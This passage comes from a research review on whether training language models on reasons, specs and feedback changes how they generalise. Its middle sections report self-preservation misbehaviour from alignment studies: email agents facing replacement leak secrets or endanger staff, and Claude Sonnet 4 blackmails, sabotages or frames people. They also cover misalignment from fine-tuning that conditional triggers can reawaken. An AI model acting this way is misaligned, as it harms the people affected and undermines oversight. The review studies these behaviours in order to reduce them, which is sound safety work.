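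Edwards tested both possibilities, first changing the expert's rule to fit the data and then changing the data to fit the rule. Each version identified half of the cases, so the scores couldn't show whether the expert or the data was wrong, and Edwards left the question open. The expert's reason for the rule might have settled it. For example, if the expert had said that the fungus needs wet leaves to spread, a plant pathologist could have checked that without using the disputed cases.

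### Decision steps inferred from tutors' replies

A language model can also study experts' decisions and describe what it finds in ordinary language. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions are useful. They used maths tutoring conversations with pupils in the first to fifth grades, each ending with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. An expert teacher had written what they would have said instead, in effect correcting the novice without explaining why.

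In one conversation, the pupil answers that Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt, but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

Cho and colleagues gave 320 such conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions. One version had eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and finish with encouragement. They also had GPT-4o write a version limited to three steps, and one without seeing any conversations.

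They compared these with a framework that other researchers had built from interviews with four expert maths tutors. The framework lists options for three decisions: what type of error the pupil made, which strategy to use, and what the tutor intends to achieve with it. Error types include guesses and careless slips, for instance, and strategies include hints and worked examples.

In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes using each kind of guidance, and also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second study, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring took part in one of five conditions, four with guidance and one without. Each person replied to five mistakes. The outcome was how far their replies fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake, averaged over usefulness and caring.

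| Guidance | GPT-4o's gain over no guidance | Novices' shortfall against experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps written without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps from conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Three steps from conversations | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The steps from conversations scored 0.25 points higher than the interview framework in the first study and 0.52 points higher in the second, and both differences were statistically significant. Novices who used these steps scored about as well as the experts. But the effect was modest compared with everything else that affected the scores. In a simpler analysis of the second study, the type of guidance explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the shortfall.

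Most of the advantage was in tone. Among the novices, the steps from conversations beat the interview framework by 0.82 points on caring but did not differ significantly on usefulness. In the first study, the gains were 0.45 for caring, 0.12 for sounding human and 0.17 for usefulness, the last of which narrowly missed significance. This is probably because the eight steps have the tutor begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of the novices' replies began with something like "Good try". In the interview framework, encouragement is one option among many.

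That makes this an imperfect comparison of interviewing with observation. One set of guidance is a list of instructions, while the other is a scheme for classifying errors and strategies, and novices may find instructions easier to follow. The three-step version supports this suspicion, because it came from the same conversations but left out the explicit advice to be encouraging, and it did not significantly outperform the interview framework in either study.

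### Evidence that the model learned more than style

Cho and colleagues argue that GPT-4o learned how the experts made decisions and didn't merely copy their style. They first varied the number of example conversations. With one to three, the quality of the replies was unstable and close to or below the experts' level. With many more, it settled above that level, and adding further conversations didn't necessarily help. They interpret this learning curve as a sign that the model was extracting decision patterns. But a model might also need more than three examples to recognise a stylistic habit, such as opening with praise, so the curve fits either explanation.

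Their second check is more convincing. They replaced the steps with published tips for writing tutors, with the same tips with mathematical terms swapped in, and with general advice from two sources on handling wrong answers. The steps from conversations led to better replies than either set of writing tips. The steps did no better overall than the general advice, but they scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness than its two sources, one of which scored higher on caring. The steps therefore contained something helpful about teaching maths that the general advice lacked.

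It is less clear that this benefit came from the experts' replies. Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The steps from conversations again beat the interview framework. But they weren't significantly better than the steps these models wrote without seeing any conversations, so much of the benefit may have come from what the models already knew about teaching. An older, weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, produced steps that didn't improve replies and did worse than the interview framework.

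The scores also measure the quality of the tutoring, not whether it matches the experts' reasoning. In the first study, GPT-4o's replies based on the eight steps scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies, which the experts' reasons alone would hardly explain. GPT-4o may have scored its own text too highly, although the main results held when Cho and colleagues used xAI's Grok 4 Fast as the judge. Eight people with tutoring experience also rated a sample of 40 replies, and their ratings correlated well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54). The studies didn't measure whether pupils learned more.

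Even complete success on these measures would not show that the eight steps were the experts' reasons. The medical students who learned that "bacteria eat glucose" also read their test results correctly. A divergence test would need mistakes where the steps and the experts' possible reasons lead to different replies. Suppose a pupil types random numbers to get to the end of the lesson. The eight steps include acknowledging the pupil's effort. A tutor who praises pupils to reward honest attempts would reply differently, but one who praises them to keep them from giving up might still praise this pupil. The experts' replies to such pupils would help show which reason they had.

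The interview framework might do better in this case, since its first decision is whether the pupil was guessing. It also covers what the tutor intends, which is closer to a reason than anything in the eight steps. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, guidance written by GPT-4o helped novices produce more caring replies than a framework based on what experts had said about themselves did. The paper's title makes a broader claim, that language models explain experts better than experts do.

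### Dialogue compared with writing alone

Interviewers can also try to learn more from experts by asking better questions. Zou and Xu propose pairing an expert with a questioner who understands the subject well enough to follow, but not so well as to share all the expert's assumptions. The two talk instead of writing, because experts tend to edit out false starts and intermediate steps when they write. Zou and Xu intend the edited transcripts as training data for language models.

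They tested the method on judgments about fiction, mainly detective and mystery stories. Xu, the expert, wrote 20 explanations alone. Zou and Xu then produced 20 on the same topics through dialogue, which took about three hours in total. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 40 texts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without being told which method had produced each text.

| Quality | Dialogue | Written alone |
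|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Information per unit of length | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Main claims tested with "what if" questions | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Zou and Xu emphasise the first, but the scoring made it almost inevitable. The scale gave higher scores for hesitation and self-correction, which the dialogue method deliberately preserved and a polished text would normally leave out. A hesitant explanation also isn't necessarily truer, since people can hesitate while inventing a reason.

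The fourth row matters most for conveying reasons. The questioner was supposed to draw out what the expert took for granted, but the dialogues did no better at this than the texts Xu wrote alone. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have treated a technical term as if it spelled out the premise behind it, or that Xu may already state more premises in writing than most experts would. The experiment can't show how other experts and questioners would do, because it had only one pair of participants, who also designed the method and knew what they hoped to find.

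The last row concerns what may be the method's most useful technique. The questioner changes a condition that the expert has assumed without mentioning it, and asks what would follow. For a held invoice, the questioner might ask, "Would you still have held this if the supplier had been with us for ten years?" This is a divergence test put to the expert. If the expert would have decided differently, the agent learns that the supplier's history mattered, even if the expert's comment was only about the purchase order. However, the answer is a prediction about a hypothetical case, and Ericsson and Simon warn that people can't retrieve such predictions from memory. It would be safer to show the expert a real or realistic invoice and see what they decide. The low scores suggest that Zou and Xu seldom used the technique in a way the judges could recognise, and Zou and Xu acknowledge that neither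 of them had trained in it.

Zou and Xu compared only the quality of the texts and left the effect of training on them to a companion paper. In early trials for that paper, small models trained on about a hundred of the dialogues tended to write in dialogue form even when prompted for prose.

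## Training experiments that hold behaviour fixed and vary the reasons

Zou and Xu's early trials suggest that training on an explanation can teach a model the explanation's form without necessarily teaching its content. Researchers can test whether training teaches the content by training copies of one model on the same behaviour and varying only the reasons given for it. If the copies then act differently in new situations, the reasons caused the difference.

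Several groups ran experiments of this kind in 2025 and 2026, mostly to make AI agents safer. None used corrections from experts. Developers wrote the reasons or had language models write them, so the results show what a model can do with reasons that are already explicit.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

AI developers often set out how a model should behave in a document called a model spec or constitution, then fine-tune the model on examples of that behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, argue that these examples may not show which lesson the developers intended, just as the held invoice did not show the supervisor's reason. They therefore add a stage, called model spec midtraining, between training on general text and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on varied machine-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind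 it.

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used fine-tuning examples in which the assistant expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because the preferred cheeses are affordable, because they seem American, or just because of taste. The researchers wrote one spec that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on pro-American values. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese examples.

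The copy midtrained on affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The midtraining alone might have produced these differences, so Li and colleagues also tested copies that had the midtraining and some general instruction training but never saw the cheese examples. Those copies showed the values less strongly. The same cheese examples had therefore reinforced a different value in each copy, depending on the reason it had already learned.

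This works much like a divergence test, because the later questions could separate the two reasons when the cheese examples couldn't. It also suggests that a company could train agents on reasons it already has in writing. An agent trained on documents about why purchase orders matter might learn more from the same held invoices than an agent that saw only the invoices.

### Agents facing replacement

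Li and colleagues then tested for serious misbehaviour. In the test, an agent handling a company's email learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. For this test, they wrote a spec about self-preservation. It drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, not long tasks with tools.

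Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent for its successor, Qwen3-32B. When Li and colleagues instead skipped midtraining and fine-tuned the models on examples that included the assistant's step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent.

These effects are large, but the comparison is less controlled than the one with cheese, because the midtrained models had trained on an additional 41 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about the spec. The result shows that such documents help, but not whether the reasons in them helped more than the rules.

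### Examples that explain the choice

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs across three invented scenarios that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated scenarios much like these and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This only reduced the rate to 15 per cent.

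Kutasov and colleagues next generated transcripts with extra instructions for the assistant, then deleted the instructions before training, so the model trained only on the responses. The most effective instructions told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, and work within established rules even when it disagreed with them. The assistant still resisted the temptation, but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values while doing so. Training on the best of these datasets reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent.

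Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the assistant gives the user, because they had switched off its private thinking for these datasets. Such an explanation may not reflect how a model decides.

The comparison didn't hold behaviour perfectly fixed, and the weaker dataset still contained some reasons. In one transcript from that dataset, an assistant that assesses ships' propellers refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity, although most of its analysis is about the safety of the vessels. The extra instructions also asked for openness and deference to people, which may have changed what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself. The drop from 15 to 3 per cent is good evidence that fuller ethical explanations make better training examples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a reason at all.

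The more surprising result came from a smaller dataset of conversations in which a user asks for advice about a situation where breaking a norm or getting around oversight would serve a reasonable goal. Claude is not in that situation itself and only gives a considered answer. For example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why the people who run the grid should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up the approval process.

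Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts modelled on the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, which is consistent with it having learned something more general than how to pass the test.

Claude produced the advice in several steps. It drafted a dilemma from a section of Anthropic's constitution, revised the user's message, and wrote an answer under instructions to follow the constitution. It then reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit better. Skipping the revision of the user's message made no clear difference (misbehaviour was 2 per cent), but skipping the final rewrite raised misbehaviour to 19 per cent, barely better than no training.

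The unrewritten answers also gave thoughtful advice about the same dilemmas, so just including an explanation doesn't seem to help. But the rewrite could change the recommendation as well as the explanation, so it's unclear which change mattered.

### Why chat training had not covered tool use

Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. This was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but the training included hardly any cases of the model using tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training leaves a gap like this, a model falls back on expectations from its original training text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about AI systems that turn against people. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

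They also added descriptions of tools, and more varied background instructions, to the old chat exercises. The tools were useless for the tasks and the users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the misbehaviour tests. Apparently the model had partly learned a surface rule, to behave well in what looks like an ordinary chat, which no one reviewing chats would notice.

The advice conversations were ordinary chats too, and their effect did carry over to agents with tools. This is the strongest part of the case that explaining principles helps a model generalise. But the earlier chats also differed in topic. They were mostly requests for harmful help and attempts to trick the model, with few dilemmas in which a respectable goal conflicts with a rule.

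### Boxed answers and an unrelated sentence

A much simpler experiment raises a doubt about all comparisons between examples with and without reasons. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-4B, a small model, to put every final answer in a box, as mathematicians sometimes do. They fine-tuned it on 150 maths problems with boxed answers, then asked it for things like gift ideas and technical help. The model mostly left those answers unboxed, as if the rule applied only to maths.

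They then repeated the training with one sentence added to the start of every worked solution. The problems and solutions were otherwise the same.

| Sentence added to each solution | Non-maths answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question." | 44.5% |
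| Other unrelated sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

Stating the policy raised the transfer by 84 percentage points, and a sentence that didn't mention boxes could raise it by 52. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the second result, though they point out that the most effective unrelated sentence may encourage a model to treat any request as a problem with a formatted answer. If the model learned to begin its replies with that sentence, it might then have continued as it did in training and boxed the answer. This is a guess, but the sentence stating the policy does have a similar effect. When De la Fuente and Conmy began the model's reply with it, the model became more likely to box the answer.

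The policy worked about as well when it appeared at varying points in the solution, so the model can't have been relying only on an opening line. The policy also worked when the model wasn't trained to predict the boxed answers. Relevant content clearly helps, since no unrelated sentence came within 30 points of the stated policy.

De la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge that the "reason" in this experiment isn't really a reason. It doesn't explain why anyone would want a box. By the standard used for comments on corrections, it is an instruction with a wide scope, like "hold all invoices without an order". The word "always" may be the most useful part of it.

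The finding weakens some of the other experiments more than others. If almost any extra text can help a behaviour spread, then showing that examples with explanations work better than examples without them proves little about whether the content of the explanations mattered. This objection doesn't apply to the cheese experiment, because both copies trained on the same kind of documents, and extra text alone couldn't have made one copy favour affordability and the other America. It applies more to Anthropic's honeypot results, because the transcripts that worked best also contained more discussion. A control in which the assistant resisted temptation and then gave an equally long but irrelevant explanation would make those results stronger.

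In an experiment on animal welfare, De la Fuente and Conmy came closer to varying only the reasons. A language model wrote advice on food, pests and pets that gave weight to animals' suffering. It then rewrote the advice with the same recommendations but only practical reasons. For example, both versions recommend moving a harmless spider outdoors, the first because the spider may have experiences that matter and the second because this avoids a mess. Models trained on the welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on the practical ones. The models trained on welfare reasons didn't bring up animals when asked about programming.

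Here the advice stayed the same, and changing the reason changed the result. But the score measured how much concern the answers expressed, and a model trained on talk of suffering may just talk about it more. A better test would be a case where killing the spider is tidier, because the practical reason would then favour killing it while the welfare reason would still favour letting it go.

### Insecure code for a class

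A reason can also come with the request instead of the answer. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for, without warning them, also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers then kept the insecure answers the same but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not show the broad misbehaviour.

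A model that learned only what to produce should have behaved the same in both cases. Betley and colleagues suggested that the class gave the model an explanation for the code that didn't involve bad intentions.

The protection was only partial. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, on the same data. The GPT-4.1 models trained on code for a class almost never misbehaved on ordinary questions. When the researchers added wording that resembled the training requests, with a remark about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate, the models misbehaved 7.1 per cent of the time on average. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent with the added wording, so the effect depends on the model.

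For GPT-4.1, then, the stated purpose had partly become a trigger. The model generally behaved well but behaved badly when a question looked like the training data, even though preparing a class doesn't justify prejudice or bad advice.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the purpose helps because examples that surprise a model push it to change more broadly. If an instruction already leads the model to expect insecure code, training puts less pressure on it to become an assistant that writes such code unprompted. To test this, they added an instruction to the insecure-code examples and removed it after training. An instruction that described the model's code as often containing a subtle error largely prevented the broad misbehaviour. A placebo with very similar wording, which mentioned only that users often ask for code, did not.

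Content therefore mattered more here than it did for boxes, but it didn't have to be true. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked as well, even on a dataset in which the assistant merely expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on those tastes also caused broad misbehaviour, although an assistant doesn't have to be evil to have them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to train on experts' comments. Experts may give sincere and sensible reasons that are wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, and a model might generalise from a wrong reason as readily as from the right one.

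### Explained rules and more rules

Developers who want a model to handle new situations can explain their rules or write more of them. Li and colleagues compared these two approaches by writing three specs around the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules. The second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third instead added many detailed subrules, making it about as long as the second. The researchers then midtrained and fine-tuned Qwen models with each spec, using equal amounts of data.

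Adding explanations or subrules to the bare rules reduced harmful behaviour in the email test. Explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in the models' reasoning. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify the harm they were about to do. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with subrules. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6 per cent to zero with explanations and to 2 per cent with subrules.

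A later study, *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), found an even smaller difference between subrules and explained values. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote its own training dilemmas, answered them with access to a spec, and learned from the best answers. A spec with subrules did about as well as one with explained values, while a spec reduced to the titles of its principles did less well. Zhang and colleagues read this as support for detailed explanations, but the reduced spec lacked everything except the titles, so the result supports detail of any kind.

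*SIGMA* used pairs of nearly identical dilemmas in which a single differing fact, such as whether someone had authorised the action, changed the right answer. The training data therefore included divergence tests. The model may have learned from these pairs where each rule stops applying, which would leave less for an explanation to add.

There is therefore a good case for writing more rules. Subrules are easier to check than a philosophy of self-preservation, and overall they have performed as well or nearly as well so far. An explanation should have its greatest advantage in situations that no subrule covers, like the dying child who needed tetracycline. But a test will rarely include such situations if the people who write it have the same dangers in mind as the people who write the subrules.

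More fine-tuning data may also reduce the advantage of midtraining. Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples with midtraining fixed. Midtraining helped at every size, and with it Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many examples with reasoning to reach a given result. But at the largest sizes, fine-tuning on examples with reasoning caught up, and both methods brought that model's harmful actions close to zero. They note that the test was then too easy to distinguish the two methods.

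This weakens the case for a separate set of documents more than the case for giving reasons, because the examples that caught up also contained reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found a sign that models use such reasoning when they decide. Their trained model misbehaved in 3.8 per cent of runs of the email test, but in 38.4 per cent when they switched off its thinking before it answered. The original model's rate rose much less, from 79.1 to 84.0 per cent. Much of the improvement from training seems to depend on the model thinking before it answers, so an agent set to answer quickly might lose it.

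### When the examples contradict the reason

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter version of the cheese experiment, in which both copies of the model are trained on the same decisions. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter. The charter gives each voyage to a qualified crew, with priority for crews that have had the fewest voyages that year. Another copy was trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. Both copies were then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew due the voyage under the charter was also the cheapest.

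On new cases where the charter and profit pointed to different crews, the charter copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheaper crew 92 per cent. So far, this confirms Li and colleagues' result on a larger model with a cleaner test.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with assignments that favoured the opposite motive. The documents, by comparison, had amounted to 190 million tokens. After the change, the charter copy followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheaper crew only 46 per cent of the time. In conversation, the charter copy still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

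Baines and colleagues see this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, but it can also be read more charitably as a reasonable update under Bayes' rule. Only the 164 altered examples distinguish the two motives, and they all favour the same one. A learner that gives more weight to what people do than to what they say should therefore update towards that motive. This is a problem for developers because the learner can't tell a deliberate exception from a mistake. A supervisor who writes that missing purchase orders are what matters, but holds one invoice in fifty for some other reason, may be teaching that other reason.

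Reasons and descriptions also did little for rules that the examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller Google model. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. In a separate test with an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some of its rules made models less likely to follow the others.

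This is weaker evidence about reasons than about rules, because the charter is largely a procedure with a fixed order for breaking ties. Someone who understood the ideal of fairness behind it still couldn't deduce that a crew's registry rank comes last. A clause that follows from a stated reason might carry over better.

### What later training does to a learned reason

Developers usually train a model in several rounds, and the evidence is mixed on whether these effects survive later rounds. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of training on documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning on safety exercises. However, Baines and colleagues cite research at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model was then trained to reason step by step.

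Their own dispatcher experiments also had poor results with reinforcement learning. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance by 34 percentage points in a Google model that learned by imitating the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points when the model learned through reinforcement learning without thinking before it answered. A version that did think first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew.

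Harmless training can undo the effect too. De la Fuente and Conmy took the Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had released and trained them further on the original model's answers to everyday requests. At the worst point, the model that had only been fine-tuned had lost 88 per cent of its improvement on the misbehaviour test, while the midtrained model had lost 39 per cent. They ran this once for each model, so the direction of the result, which favours midtraining, is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

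The same further training restored the model's ability to answer difficult science questions, which the safety training had damaged. A company that fine-tuned its invoice agent again to improve its arithmetic could therefore erase what the agent had learned about purchase orders, even while every arithmetic test showed an improvement. De la Fuente and Conmy partly solved this problem by mixing the model's own everyday answers into the safety training from the start. The model then kept both the good behaviour and most of its ability.

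### From written reasons to experts' corrections

The reasons in these experiments were prepared much more carefully than those an agent is likely to get from a busy supervisor. Li and colleagues' documents discussed one coherent spec from many angles, and Claude was given the relevant principles when it rewrote each piece of advice. The closest match to a comment on a correction is the sentence about boxes, which was short and added little to the instruction. Even that sentence was included with every example and was true of each one.

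A company could try to close the gap by having a language model expand its supervisors' comments into documents. But the model would have to fill in whatever a comment like "no purchase order" left out, and if it guessed wrong, the agent would be trained on thousands of well-written documents that give the wrong reason.

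## Experiments on whether agents use the explanation in written feedback

A supervisor can also send an agent a comment directly, as a message about its latest draft. Agents often fix mistakes on a second attempt even without a comment, so researchers have to measure the comment's effect against a plain retry. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports this comparison for a large and a small model that revised flawed answers. When researchers had introduced the flaws, the large model fixed 95.6 per cent with feedback and 86.3 per cent without, while the small model fixed 77.9 and 42.7 per cent. On more natural examples, the figures were 89 and 70 per cent for the large model, and 53 and 26 per cent for the small one. The feedback evidently contained information that the models couldn't find by rereading the answer.

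That information usually covers what was wrong and seldom why it matters. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), people's comments to chatbots were almost entirely about the output at hand, and one participant said that explaining why a response is wrong "is hard".

### Accurate feedback that models don't fully use

Even with very good feedback, models fail to correct some mistakes. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at each question in nine sets of problems, mostly in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

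Explanations helped much more than a bare notice that the answer was wrong. On a mathematics competition, they raised the final accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 26.7 percentage points, to 73.3 per cent. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. On the competition problems, the best models were still 15 to 25 per cent short after ten attempts.

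Jiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 never corrected. Between 62.8 and 100 per cent, depending on the model and the set of problems, were cases of "feedback resistance", in which the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to incorporate it. Most of the other errors involved poor feedback. Two people checked a sample of the classifications and agreed with 96 per cent of them.

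"Resistance" may be too strong a word, because the category doesn't separate models that ignore a hint from those that interpret it correctly but can't do the calculation. The hardest task was multiplication with ordinary digits under the rules of base 16, where no model got more than 20 per cent right. The feedback on this task was imperfect, but that doesn't fully explain the low scores. A company with unusual payment rules might have a similar problem, since its agent would have to override what it had learned from ordinary practice.

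Jiang and colleagues could not find the cause of this resistance. Models were no more resistant when they were confident, when the subject was familiar or when a problem needed more steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any the model had already tried helped but didn't close the gap.

Training can reduce the problem. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models also left many errors after several rounds of feedback. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations between a student and a teacher. The same model could play both roles, because the teacher's only advantage was access to the solution. The student earned a reward if it reached the right answer within a fixed number of turns.

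After this training, Flash nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test with feedback. It also made better use of feedback in coding and logic puzzles, although it had practised only on mathematics. Untrained models tended to repeat their first answer. In a related experiment, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way were also more likely to ask for missing information before answering. An invoice agent with that habit might ask why the supervisor had held a payment.

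### Repeating a call that has just failed

A model might repeat a rejected answer because the answer is still in its context. Agents usually keep a transcript of their tool calls (short commands, such as one to create a calendar event) and the results. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested how a failed call affects six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test item contained a call with a deliberate mistake, such as a missing argument or a badly formatted date. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write this call before and after the transcript showed it failing with an error message.

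After a call failed, all six models became more likely to make the same call again. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the faulty call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always picked the most likely next token, they produced the exact faulty call on 19 per cent of items, compared with none before the failure. Nearly all the exact repeats came from three models in the SmolLM2 family, and two other models never repeated a call exactly.

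The transcript contains both the text of the call and the message that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no sign of how the call had gone. If *p* is the probability of writing the same call again, the total change splits into two parts:

log *p*(after error) − log *p*(before) = [log *p*(after neutral message) − log *p*(before)] + [log *p*(after error) − log *p*(after neutral message)].

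The first bracket measures the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the second measures the added effect of the error message. Gumaan reports both in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. For tool calls, the text of the call added 14.5 nats on average and the error message added another 2.8. The total is large because a call is many tokens long. The average per token is about one nat.

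Both the text and the message made a repeat more likely, but the effect of the text was typically about six times as large. Gumaan suggests that the message had this effect because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second test, three of the models repaired Python programs using real error output. The message made repetition slightly less likely in that test, but the effect of the text was about 61 times as large.

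The quality of the explanation made little difference to how likely the agent was to repeat a failed call. A longer error message that included the tool's correct usage and named the right argument changed the log-probability of a repeat by 0.2 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect either. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the increase in the log-probability of a repeat, but a bare note that an attempt had failed reduced it at least as much.

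Explanations could still be useful, because an agent can avoid an old mistake without finding the right call. Gumaan also let one model work freely on 24 tasks. Blocking exact repeats reduced them from 31 to 8 per cent of failed actions, but the model solved no more tasks. When told not to repeat itself, it solved 58 per cent of tasks instead of 42, although the fall in repeats was too small to be statistically significant. Gumaan has no explanation for this.

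The feedback in these tests came from software, and the models were very small by current standards. Larger models in the same family showed a weaker effect, so it may be negligible in the agents that companies use. However, the prompts in Jiang and colleagues' experiments also contained every earlier wrong answer, so copying may account for some of the resistance they found in much larger models. Giving a model the comment without the rejected draft would test this.

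### From critiques to better first attempts

A supervisor also wants a comment to improve later work done without comments. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to achieve this. The learner was Llama 3.1-8B, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the critiques. Ordinary training on two attempts, with a critique in between, improved the learner's second attempts. Its first attempts, made before any critique, were usually little better than after training on scores alone.

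Their first solution, self-distillation, trains the model to produce its revised answer straight away:

1. The model answers a problem *x* with a first attempt *y*.
2. The critic writes a critique *c*.
3. The model reads *x*, *y* and *c*, and writes a revised answer *y′*.
4. Training adjusts log π(*y′* | *x*), the log-probability of giving the revised answer when the model has seen only the problem. The adjustment is proportional to the score of *y′* minus the average score of the first attempts.

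The method makes a revision more likely as a first attempt if it beats the average first attempt, and less likely if it is worse. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces a similar method that can learn from programs' error messages.

The second solution also trains the model to predict the critique from the problem and its own attempt. This raises log π(*c* | *x*, *y*), so the model learns to anticipate the critic's objections.

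The table shows how well the trained models did on their first attempts, without critiques. The first three rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are scores out of 10 from a language model.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Finding the shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
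| Mathematics problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Short stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Other kinds of writing | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

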